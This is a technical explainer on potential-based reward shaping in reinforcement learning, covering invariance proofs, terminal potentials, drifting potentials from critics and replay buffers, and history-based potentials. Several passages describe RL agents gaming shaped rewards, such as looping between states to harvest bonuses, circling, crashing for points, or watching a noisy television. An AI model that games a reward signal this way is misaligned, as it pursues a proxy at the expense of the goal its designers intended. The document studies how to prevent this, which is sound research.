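# Reward shaping with potentials that drift during training: learned critics, normalized inputs and replay buffers

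## What does shaping with a fixed potential guarantee?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In many tasks reward is rare. A robot in a maze may be rewarded only at the exit, so it has nothing to learn from until it first reaches the exit by chance. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way, such as one for each step that brings the robot closer to the exit. This can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

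A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a kind of shaping in which the agent gains nothing from such circling. A function Φ, called a potential, assigns each state a number, and the agent is rewarded for the change in that number. They proved that this doesn't change which behaviour is best. Their proof assumes that Φ stays the same throughout training. In deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, Φ often changes while the agent trains, and the guarantee then depends on details of the implementation. The proof for a fixed Φ shows where those details matter.

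### The setting

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in a state s leads to a next state s', and a reward for each transition. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the return of a trajectory is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

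The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-value under an optimal policy, so an agent with access to Q* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning estimates Q* from experience. After each transition, it moves its estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards the target r + γ max Q(s',a'), where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. Updating an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping. Q-learning converges to Q* if it uses a table with one entry per state and action, visits every entry enough times and shrinks the step size suitably (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

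Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The learned estimate of future reward, V(s) for states or Q(s,a) for actions in states, is called the critic. A target network, which is a delayed copy of the critic, stabilizes training by supplying learning targets that do not shift with every update. A replay buffer stores past transitions so that the agent can reuse them, learning from random samples.

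### Why the extra rewards cancel

For a transition from s to s', the shaping reward is

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent trains on the task reward plus F. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), and only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. This cancelling is known as telescoping. For a trajectory of N steps it leaves

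γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero and shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, work out the analogy with physics that gave potentials their name. The energy it takes to move a body through a conservative force field depends only on where the path starts and ends. The idea is older than its name in reinforcement learning, and the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

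A second proof works state by state. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E is the average over possible next states:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s',a') ].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s') inside the average and take it away again within the maximum:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s')) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action in a state, so the order of the actions doesn't change. The shaped task therefore has exactly the same optimal policies as the original, a property called policy invariance. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the original paper, adds that the same identity holds for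 the Q-values of any policy. A policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is therefore nearly optimal in the original too.

In a small example, three states, A, B and G, lie in a row. Entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In A and B the agent can go forward or back, and going back from A leaves it in A. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the potentials are Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 6 and Φ(G) = 0.

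| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward F | Q* without shaping | Q* with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forward to B | 0 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| A back to A | 0 | −0.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| B forward to G | 10 | −6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| B back to A | 0 | −4.2 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

Both action values in A fall by 2 and both in B fall by 6. The action gap, the difference between the best and second-best action values in a state, stays at 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B. Shaping does not favor delaying the goal, even though the step into it carries a shaping reward of −6. The direct route from A earns 3.4 + 0.9 × (−6) = −2 in discounted shaping rewards, and a route that turns back once, A to B to A to B to G, also earns 3.4 − 3.78 + 2.754 − 4.374 = −2. The detour delays the reward of 10, which lowers the agent's return by exactly as much as it did before shaping.

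If F is instead a plain bonus of 4 for every move from A to B, with nothing for the way back, going straight to G is worth 4 + 9 = 13, while moving between A and B forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.81), about 21. The best policy therefore never reaches the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested such a bonus on two small grid mazes, one with walls and one with lava. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and rewarded every step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal without penalizing steps away. None of 20 runs learned either task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. The same distance signal in potential form did not have this effect.

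### What the converse does and does not rule out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other form of additive shaping may produce suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the MDP. For any bonus that is not of the potential form, some combination of transition probabilities and task rewards makes the bonus lead to a suboptimal policy, but the same bonus can be harmless in a particular task. In the chain above, an extra +1 for stepping from B into G is not of the potential form, but it does no harm because going forward was already best. In another task with the same states, where G is the second-best place to end, it could make the agent choose G over the best ending. Bahrpeyma (2026) states the converse in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* as the claim that no other form is guaranteed to be safe for all transition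 dynamics.

Designers usually know something about the dynamics, such as that a robot cannot jump across the room. Jenner and colleagues show that even when the designer knows which transitions are impossible, potential shaping is often still the only additive form that is safe in every MDP compatible with that knowledge. This holds if, wherever a state has two possible successors, the known facts leave open the possibility that different actions lead to them.

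### Why terminal states need potential zero

For an episode that stops after N steps, the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not vanish. It can change which policy is best, because the last state depends on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which a state with potential 0 leads to either of two terminal states. Entering the first earns a task reward of 0, and entering the second earns 100. If the first has potential 1000, the second has potential 10, and γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the state with the lower task reward. This happens for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. If both terminal potentials are zero, the shaped rewards equal the task rewards of 0 and 100.

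The remedy is to set Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever an episode ends. Dropping the shaping reward on the final transition instead, as Grześ had proposed in earlier work, does not solve the problem, because the sum then stops one state earlier and leaves the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's actions. Giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential C is not enough in general either. In an undiscounted task that always ends at some goal, every policy collects C and nothing changes. With discounting, the leftover is γ^N C, which for positive C is larger the sooner the episode ends, and so favours ending early. As Bahrpeyma points out, a learned potential will not automatically be zero at terminal states, so the programmer has to set it to zero there.

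Grześ requires zero potential at any state where a trajectory stops, even if a time limit stops it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at a time limit, arguing that the state is not truly terminal. The right choice depends on how the learner treats the cutoff. If it assigns no value to the future after the cutoff, the leftover remains, so the potential must be zero. If it bootstraps from the critic's estimate for the last state, a correct estimate in the shaped task is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover. In the grid mazes the difference was small, because with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

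Setting the potential to zero at terminal states guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can make bad endings attractive while the agent is learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rise towards zero at the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps straight to zero. Halfway along the path, with a potential based on straight-line distance, that step earns a shaping reward of +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. An agent still acting almost at random has not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 training steps, with a view of 7 by 7 cells, 53% of episodes under this potential ended in lava, compared with 23% for agents without shaping.

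### Shaping as a head start

In tabular Q-learning, a fixed potential helps in the same way as adding that potential to the initial Q-values, as Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀(s,a), while another receives none and starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both learn from the same experiences, each update changes the two tables by the same amount, so they always differ by Φ(s).

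The chain shows the first step of the induction. Let the shaped learner start with all its values at zero, and let both learners move halfway to their targets after a step from A to B. The shaped learner has a target of 3.4, so its entry for A moves from 0 to 1.7. The unshaped learner's entry starts at 2, the potential of A, and moves to 3.7 because its target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The two entries still differ by 2. A fixed potential therefore acts like a set of starting values. Tabular Q-learning converges to the right answer from any starting values, which also explains why a fixed potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

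The equivalence holds only if both learners choose actions by the differences between Q-values in a state. Picking the highest value meets this condition, and so do the usual ways of adding random exploration. A rule that tries any action with a value below a fixed threshold does not. The proof also assumes that the Q-values are stored in a table. A neural network has no separate entries to fill in, because its first outputs come from its initial weights and an update for one state changes the values of others. Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open and suggested that shaping might offer something there that initialization could not.

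Poor starting values can also slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal to reach, values that start below the optimum can make the time needed to find the goal exponential in the number of states and actions. The mazes show how much the choice of potential matters in deep reinforcement learning as well, even between two potentials that both satisfy the theorem. In the lava maze with the 7 by 7 view, the average success rate over training was 0.56 without shaping, 0.45 with straight-line distance as the potential, and 0.84 with the length of the shortest safe path. Yet in the walled maze with a 5 by 5 view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while every run without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not explain the failures.

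### How the potential comes to move

All of this supposes that the Φ added on arrival at a state is the Φ subtracted on leaving it. In deep reinforcement learning there are three common ways for Φ to change during training:

- The agent's critic may serve as the potential, in which case every learning update changes Φ.
- Running normalization may rescale the inputs to Φ by a mean and standard deviation that the program keeps updating, so that the same physical state receives a different potential later in training.
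- A replay buffer may hold shaping rewards from an earlier Φ, and the agent then learns from them alongside rewards from the current one.

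## When does the guarantee survive a potential that changes over time?

Until 2012 every proof of policy invariance assumed a fixed potential, although several programs already changed theirs during training. Laud had argued in a 2004 doctoral thesis that an agent cannot settle on a policy until its potential has settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the best policy stays the same even under a potential that never settles, as long as the shaping reward has the form

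F(s,t,s',t') = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t).

Here t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived at s and s'. Under the rule of matched versions, the program reads the potential of each state once, on arrival. It adds γ times that value to the reward for the step into the state and subtracts the value itself from the reward for the step out, even if Φ has changed in between.

### The proof

Take any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … and write p_j for Φ(s_j,t_j), the number that the program reads on arriving at the j-th state. The shaped return is the sum of γ^j (r_j + γp_{j+1} − p_j) over all steps j. Its potential terms are

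(γp₁ + γ²p₂ + γ³p₃ + …) − (p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + γ³p₃ + …) = −p₀.

So shaping changes the return only by −Φ(s₀,t₀). The values p₁ and p₂ cancel however the program computed them, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The same sum can start at any state s in the middle of a trajectory. Averaging it over everything that may follow action a in s gives the shaped Q-value, Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,t). The program reads Φ(s,t) before the agent chooses its action, so the Q-values of all actions in s fall by the same amount and their order doesn't change. With a fixed potential, that amount is always Φ(s), and shaping acts like a set of initial Q-values. With a changing potential, the amount varies over time, so no initial Q-table can reproduce the effect on learning, as Devlin and Kudenko proved.

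Their theorem also covers several agents learning at once, where it guarantees that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) had already shown this for fixed potentials in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. The 2012 proof applies the identity above to each agent's return separately, so each agent can have its own changing potential. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a small two-agent coordination game, agents without shaping learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Agents with randomly changing potentials learned it more often, and they never settled on a joint policy outside the equilibria.

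### The conditions

Devlin and Kudenko's formula adds only one requirement, matched versions of the potential, to the older one that γ in F must equal the agent's own discount factor. Bahrpeyma restates the theorem with two more requirements, one for tasks that never end and one for episodic tasks.

In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds over all states and times, so that the leftover term γ^T p_T vanishes as T grows. A changing potential can outgrow the discounting even with finitely many states. If γ is 0.99 and the program multiplies Φ by 1/0.99 (about 1% growth) at every step, then γ^T p_T never shrinks, and the agent does best by staying where the original potential was high.

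In an episode, the last term is γ^N p_N. Setting the potential to zero wherever the episode ends removes this term, as it does for fixed potentials. Grześ states that the same analysis applies to changing potentials. He adds that with several agents, a non-zero final potential can create a Nash equilibrium that the original game did not have.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general condition for episodic tasks. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged if, at every step t, the expected value of γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the action taken at that step. A final potential of zero is one way to satisfy this, because only −Φ_t remains and the action at step t cannot change it. The paper also converts bonuses for novelty or surprise, which normally change the optimal policies, into potential form. The agent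 receives the bonuses during the episode and, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), at the last step loses all the bonuses it has accumulated.

### What remains when the versions do not match

The most natural way to program shaping breaks the rule. After each step the program evaluates the current potential network on both s and s', computes γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and then updates the network. Call the version in force at step t Φ_t. The shaping reward is then

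F_t = γΦ_t(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t).

For the step into s_{t+1} the program adds Φ_t(s_{t+1}). One step later it subtracts Φ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}), which comes from the updated network. With the discounting of the whole return, the two leave

γ^(t+1) [Φ_t(s_{t+1}) − Φ_{t+1}(s_{t+1})]

at every state between the first and the last. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive this term. It is the drift of the state's potential with its sign reversed, so the agent gains by entering states whose potential is about to fall and loses by entering states whose potential is about to rise.

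The chain of states A, B and G from the previous section shows the effect, with the same rewards and discount factor. The potential of G stays at 0, but the other two now fall during the episode:

| Version | Φ(A) | Φ(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Φ₀ | 2 | 6 |
| Φ₁ | 1 | 5 |
| Φ₂ | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the agent starts in A, wastes one step by going back, and then walks to G, passing through A, A, B and G.

| Step | F with matched versions | F with one version at both ends |
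|---|---|---|
| A back to A | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| A forward to B | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 | 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 |
| B forward to G | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Discounted sum | −1.1 + 1.53 − 2.43 = −2 | −0.2 + 3.15 − 2.43 = 0.52 |

With matched versions, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −2, which is −Φ₀(A), as the theorem requires. Using a single version at both ends of each transition raises the sum by 2.52. This matches the formula, which gives 0.9 × (2 − 1) for the second visit to A plus 0.81 × (5 − 3) for B.

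The surplus matters because it depends on the route. The direct route, A to B to G, collects a surplus of only 0.9 × (6 − 5) = 0.9. Without shaping, the direct route is worth 9 and the detour 8.1. Matched versions lower both values by 2, to 7 and 6.1, so the direct route is still better. With one version at both ends, the direct route is worth 7.9 and the detour 8.62, so the agent does better by taking the detour.

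A mismatch is harmless if the task never ends and each update shifts the potential of all states by the same amount, because the leftover is then the same on every trajectory. More generally, if no state's potential moves by more than δ per step, the leftovers add up to at most γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 99δ, so a drift that is tiny compared with a single reward can still outweigh a small difference in return between two policies.

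### Steps within an episode and updates during training

The formulas so far use one index, t, for both the agent's steps and the versions of the potential. Bahrpeyma uses separate indices, t for transitions in the environment and k for revisions of the potential, and writes k(t) for the version in force at transition t. The two indices match only if the program revises Φ at every step.

Many programs update Φ less often. If Φ changes only between episodes, k stays constant during each episode, so the same version is used on arrival at a state and on departure, and even the careless code above satisfies the rule. The shaping rewards for each episode, computed as the program collects it, telescope to −Φ_k(s₀). If Φ(A) is 2 in one episode and 5 in the next, every policy starting from A loses 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so neither loss favors any policy.

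In Keddouri and colleagues' system, a language model turns an operator's instruction, such as to avoid collisions, into five weights, and the potential is the weighted sum of five hand-designed features of the state. Their derivation of the leftover term treats the weights as changing from one step to the next. In their experiments, however, the program queries the language model only at episode boundaries, so Φ_t and Φ_{t+1} are the same function throughout an episode and every leftover term inside it is zero. These terms therefore cannot explain why frequent updates caused success to collapse in one of the three tasks. Keddouri and colleagues also name mechanisms that do fit the design, including a replay buffer that mixes shaping rewards from up to 5,000 episodes and a learning target that moves with every update.

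Updating Φ in the middle of an episode creates one mismatch, at the agent's current state. The program can avoid this by storing the potential it computed on arrival and subtracting that value on departure, instead of evaluating the network again. Devlin and Kudenko's experiments did this, assigning each state a new random potential when the agent entered and subtracting the same value when it left.

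### What the potential may depend on

In the theorem, the potential is Φ(s,t), a function of the state and the time. In a real training run, the potential usually depends on other things too, such as a network's weights. Bahrpeyma holds that a guarantee then applies only to a decision process whose states include everything Φ depends on, and distinguishes five cases.

| What Φ depends on | Example | Process to which the guarantee would apply |
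|---|---|---|
| A schedule set in advance | A distance potential that fades out over training | The original states, each paired with the update count k |
| A statistic that evolves as a Markov chain, so that its present value is enough to predict the next | A summary of how often the agent has visited each state | The original states, each paired with the statistic |
| The learner's own parameters, buffer or policy | A critic | States that also contain all of these quantities |
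| The full history, with no shorter summary | A bonus computed from everything the agent has seen | Histories in place of states |
| Information from after the transition | An arrival potential recomputed later in training, beside the old departure potential | None |

By this account, only a schedule or a statistic that contains everything relevant gives a claim that one can check in terms of the original task. If the potential depends on the learner, the enlarged process is enormous and differs between learners, and no one has established that it is stationary, meaning that its rules don't change over time. Bahrpeyma concludes that invariance in the original MDP does not follow.

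The theorem of Forbes and colleagues is more general because it lets Φ depend on every trajectory of the training run, which covers any network trained on that data. If the versions of the potential match and the final potential is zero, their condition holds for a critic just as it does for a schedule, since the program has computed Φ_t before the agent acts. Each episode's starting potential is fixed before the agent moves, so the telescoping sum preserves the ranking of policies by expected return within that episode, however the potentials were computed. But the shaped reward for going from s to s' now also depends on the state of the learner. No fixed MDP over the original states describes the shaped task, so there is no fixed table of shaped Q-values for Q-learning to converge to. The ranking is therefore unchanged when a critic supplies the potential, but convergence proofs that assume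 a fixed MDP don't apply.

For potentials over histories, *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proves a weaker guarantee that does not need a final potential of zero. It requires the potential to be bounded and never decrease during training. Such a potential must converge, so after some point its total remaining rise is smaller than any chosen positive amount. From then on, the agent can gain almost nothing by raising the potential, and the policy that maximizes the shaped return comes within any chosen margin of the optimal return. The theorem does not cover policies before that point.

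The guarantee fails when the shaping term uses information from after the transition, for the reason already given. If the program replaces the arrival potential in a stored transition with one from a much later version Φ_m but leaves the departure potentials as they were, the potentials at s_{t+1} no longer cancel. They leave γ^(t+1)[Φ_m(s_{t+1}) − Φ_{t+1}(s_{t+1})], which includes the drift from thousands of updates. Recomputing both the arrival and departure potentials with Φ_m instead gives ordinary shaping with a fixed potential.

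Bahrpeyma's list leaves out potentials that also depend on the action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian and colleagues, describes an attempt by Harutyunyan and colleagues to extend the 2012 result to such potentials. In Harutyunyan's method, a potential Φ_t(s,a) was learned from an expert's advice, and the agent chose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ₀(s,a), where Q is the shaped value. But the telescoping sum from step t leaves −Φ_t(s,a), so adding Φ₀(s,a) leaves an error of Φ₀(s,a) − Φ_t(s,a), which can differ between actions. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method does not always preserve the optimal policy.

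### How later papers read the theorem

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use the 2012 theorem, which Kudenko also co-wrote, to justify improving a potential throughout training. In their system, a vision-language model compares pairs of images from the task, and a network trained on these comparisons supplies the potential. They take care to meet the theorem's conditions. The potential always lies between 0 and 0.9 and is zero in terminal states. It changes only between blocks of data collection, and after each change the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer. The agent therefore learns from one version of the potential at a time, so Ng, Harada and Russell's original theorem applies to each version separately, and the 2012 result adds little.

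Keddouri and colleagues describe Devlin and Kudenko's theorem as a result for on-policy learning, in which the agent learns only about the policy it is currently following. Elsewhere in the same paper, they cite it as requiring a stationary potential, the assumption Devlin and Kudenko set out to remove. The on-policy description is also inaccurate. The proof compares returns and does not refer to a learning algorithm, and Devlin and Kudenko's experiments used tabular Q-learning, an off-policy method that estimates the value of the best policy while the agent follows a more exploratory one. Keddouri and colleagues are still right about replay. The agents in those experiments had no buffer and used each transition once, just after it happened, so the experiments offer no evidence about stored rewards.

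*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) interprets the 2012 theorem more cautiously, as covering a specific structure and not any bonus that varies over time. The paper studies rewards written by a language model. These rewards include penalties for stagnation and lack the factor γ, so the paper claims no guarantee for them.

Bahrpeyma reads the theorem as covering the shaped decision problem but not how the agent learns, including whether it replays old data. This reading matches the proof. Devlin and Kudenko go further than their proof when they state that a single agent will converge to the optimal policy if the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. Those conditions normally include a fixed reward distribution, and the telescoping argument does not show that an agent will converge without one. As support, they report a maze experiment in which agents learned the shortest route although their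 potentials never settled. The program drew each state's potential from a fixed range, so the potentials were noisy but their averages did not drift.

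## Can an agent earn reward by moving its own potential?

In the chain example with changing potentials, Φ fell regardless of what the agent did, and the agent could only choose when to be in each state. Many potentials, however, change in response to the agent's behavior. A visit makes a state less novel, a network that predicts the next observation improves with training, and a critic shifts with every batch of experience. If a program uses one version of the potential at both ends of a transition, an agent whose own arrival makes the potential fall can deliberately collect the resulting surplus.

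### A loop between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each have potential 1.0 when left alone and 0.5 just after a visit. A state's potential recovers as soon as the agent leaves. The agent steps from A to B, and the program evaluates both states before it registers the visit to B. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.49. B's potential then drops to 0.5 and A's recovers to 1.0, so the step back also earns 0.49. Alternating forever gives a discounted return of 0.49/(1 − 0.99) = 49, so the agent would keep alternating rather than reach a goal that gives a one-time reward of 10.

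| Potentials in the shaping reward | Reward per step when alternating | Total, alternating for ever | Total, staying in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from before the visit registers | 0.99 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.49 | 49 | −0.5 |
| Both from after the visit registers | 0.99 × 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.505 | −50.5 | −0.5 |
| Matched versions, each read on arrival | 0.99 × 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.01 | −1 | −1 |

Registering the visit slightly earlier penalizes any movement instead of rewarding pacing. With matched versions, an agent loses the same total reward whether it paces or stays. An agent that stays in A loses 0.505 on its first step and 0.005 on each later one, which again adds up to −1, the negative of the starting potential.

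The loop in the table can keep earning reward because its potentials rise again after they fall. A potential of 1/n, where n counts all visits to a state since training began, falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and never rises, so the surplus from any one state adds up to at most 1 over all of training. The agent can collect this novelty bonus only once. If the counts restart with each episode, the bonus renews each time. Prediction errors and critic estimates can rise again at any point.

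### What resistance to reward hacking means

*BAMDP Shaping* defines reward hacking as settling on behaviour that maximizes the combined reward at the expense of the real reward. Pacing between A and B is an example. A shaping method resists reward hacking if the shaping term gives no policy an advantage over another.

Correct shaping does not fix a bad task reward. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent in a racing game that crashed repeatedly because that scored points, although the aim was to finish first. If the points are the task reward, crashing remains optimal under correct shaping, and a helpful potential may lead the agent to learn it sooner.

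### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell treat learning as a decision problem. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent does not know which of many possible MDPs it is in. Each BAMDP state consists of the physical state and the full history of states, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is therefore a policy, since it maps histories to actions.

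Their example is a caterpillar on a weed that yields a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 0.1 probability of yielding 150 per step and otherwise yields nothing. Each trip reduces the reward by 5. With γ = 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is bare is worth about 600. The best learner explores because its plan takes into account what it may find out.

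The potential Φ(h) is a function of the history h, and the shaping reward is γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}). Φ can depend on visit counts, prediction errors or a critic, because the history determines all of them (for a critic, together with its initial weights and any random numbers used in training). A history grows with every step and never repeats, so each history has a single potential. The program adds that value once and subtracts the same value once, so the agent earns nothing by pacing between A and B.

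The result concerns meta-learning, where an outer program tunes a learning algorithm to do well across many tasks. A bonus leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged, whatever the tasks, if and only if it has this potential form. Bonuses of this form telescope, so shaping lowers every algorithm's expected lifetime return by the same amount, Φ(h₀), the potential before any experience. For the converse, Lidayan and colleagues construct a task in which a bonus of any other form reverses the order of two actions. They assume that only the outer program receives the bonuses and that the algorithm under training sees the real rewards, because otherwise the bonuses would become part of the history.

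They tested this on a game with two levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and ten pulls per game. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid first. This potential helped the outer program find a good strategy faster, and the program still converged to the optimal one. When the same count was given as a plain bonus, the resulting agent kept pulling the first lever that paid, even when it was the worse one.

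The theorem's guarantee covers the learner's performance over its lifetime, which is not always the same as ending up with the best policy. For example, if γ is small enough, the ideal caterpillar never looks at the bush.

### Potentials that only rise

Most training runs aim for a good final policy in one task. For them Lidayan and colleagues have the weaker guarantee described earlier, that a bounded potential which never falls eventually preserves near-optimality. Over an episode of N steps starting at training step t, shaping adds

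γ^N Φ(h_{t+N}) − Φ(h_t).

Only the first term depends on what the agent does. Any other policy would end the episode with a potential of at least Φ(h_t), so once the potential has nearly stopped rising, shaping can give the learner's policy only a tiny advantage.

The proof needs all episodes to be equally long, because otherwise γ^N varies and the agent can gain by ending an episode early or late. If an episode stops early, the program can give the remaining shaping rewards at once, as though the history did not change until the time limit. The proof also assumes that the learner follows the policy that maximizes its shaped return. For example, if the potential counts the different levers an agent has tried, it may stop rising only because the agent stopped trying new ones, even though a policy that tries another would still collect a bonus.

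Lidayan and colleagues used this potential in a task with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 per pull. Once the agent has tried every lever, the shaping reward with γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 on every pull. This penalty is as large as the reward, but it is the same for every lever, so it cannot affect the choice. Agents trained with this shaping reward tried more levers than agents without a bonus and still settled on the rewarding lever. A bonus for varied recent pulls made agents switch back and forth between the rewarding lever and others.

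Their larger test was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must swing up one slope to gain momentum for the other. It gets −1 per step until it reaches a flag, for up to 200 steps. The team compared three uses of the car's distance from the valley floor, with ten PPO runs for each:

- As a plain bonus, it taught the car to avoid the flag and go on collecting.
- As an ordinary potential over states, it did no harm but did not help either, perhaps because the car loses shaping reward each time it rolls back.
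- As a potential equal to the greatest distance so far in training, smoothed so that each new record moved it only halfway, it got the car to the flag sooner.

An agent can move its own prediction error, which rises when it faces something unpredictable and falls when it looks away. In the standard example, the noisy television, an agent rewarded for surprise never stops watching a screen of random images. Lidayan and colleagues built a version with eight states in a row, a reward at the far end and a television near the start. With a large enough bonus for prediction error, a Q-learning agent reliably ended up watching the television. They then replaced the bonus with two potentials: the error of a fixed model, which depends only on the state, and the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions, which never falls. Over 20 runs, agents with both potentials found the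 reward sooner than agents without any bonus and did not get stuck at the television.

Using the raw prediction error as Φ(h) would remove any gain from watching the television for a long time, because every term but the last cancels. The agent could still gain by being at the television when the episode ends. Setting the final potential to zero removes that gain too, even if the potential is not monotone.

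A real critic is not monotone either. Even a perfect critic's output falls when the agent moves to a less valuable state, and during training a learned critic's estimate for a given state rises and falls as the policy changes and the network corrects its errors. The guarantee for rising potentials therefore does not apply to critics, and shaping with one must rely on matched versions and a final potential of zero.

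### Paying the bonus back

PBIM is the conversion from the previous section, in which the agent keeps its novelty or surprise bonuses until the last step of the episode and then loses them all. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, give the formula and generalize it. If F_t is the bonus at step t, the reward at the last step, N − 1, is

F'_{N−1} = −(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

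Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the delay, so the discounted total is exactly zero. From any step t onwards, the total is only the repayment of bonuses from before t, which the agent can no longer change. This holds only if F_t does not depend on actions after t. Novelty and surprise bonuses meet this condition, but empowerment, a bonus for being in states where the agent's future actions have a large influence, does not.

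Forbes and colleagues say that an agent which has converged to an optimal policy cannot hack the converted bonus. Before it converges, the agent can still chase the bonus, and PBIM relies on this because the penalty comes so late that the agent follows the bonuses for a while before learning that they are worthless. Lidayan and colleagues object that information keeps its value after an episode ends, so taking back a bonus for gathering it sends the wrong signal. This objection concerns how well the bonus guides the agent and does not affect the proof.

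Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the program choose when to take each bonus back:

F'_t = F_t − Σ m_{t,i} F_i / γ^(t−i), summed over i from 0 to t.

Here m_{t,i} is the share of the bonus from step i that the program reclaims at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 over the episode, and the program may not reclaim a bonus before giving it. As in PBIM, no bonus may depend on later actions. PBIM is the special case where the program reclaims every bonus at the last step.

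If the method takes back each bonus one step later, the formula becomes F_t − F_{t−1}/γ. This is potential shaping with matched versions, where F_t/γ is the potential of the state just reached. In the loop between A and B, the agent receives 0.49 on the first step and about −0.005 on every later one, for a discounted sum of zero. The method can therefore correct shaping rewards computed with the same version of the potential for both states in a step, because those rewards depend only on the past and the current step.

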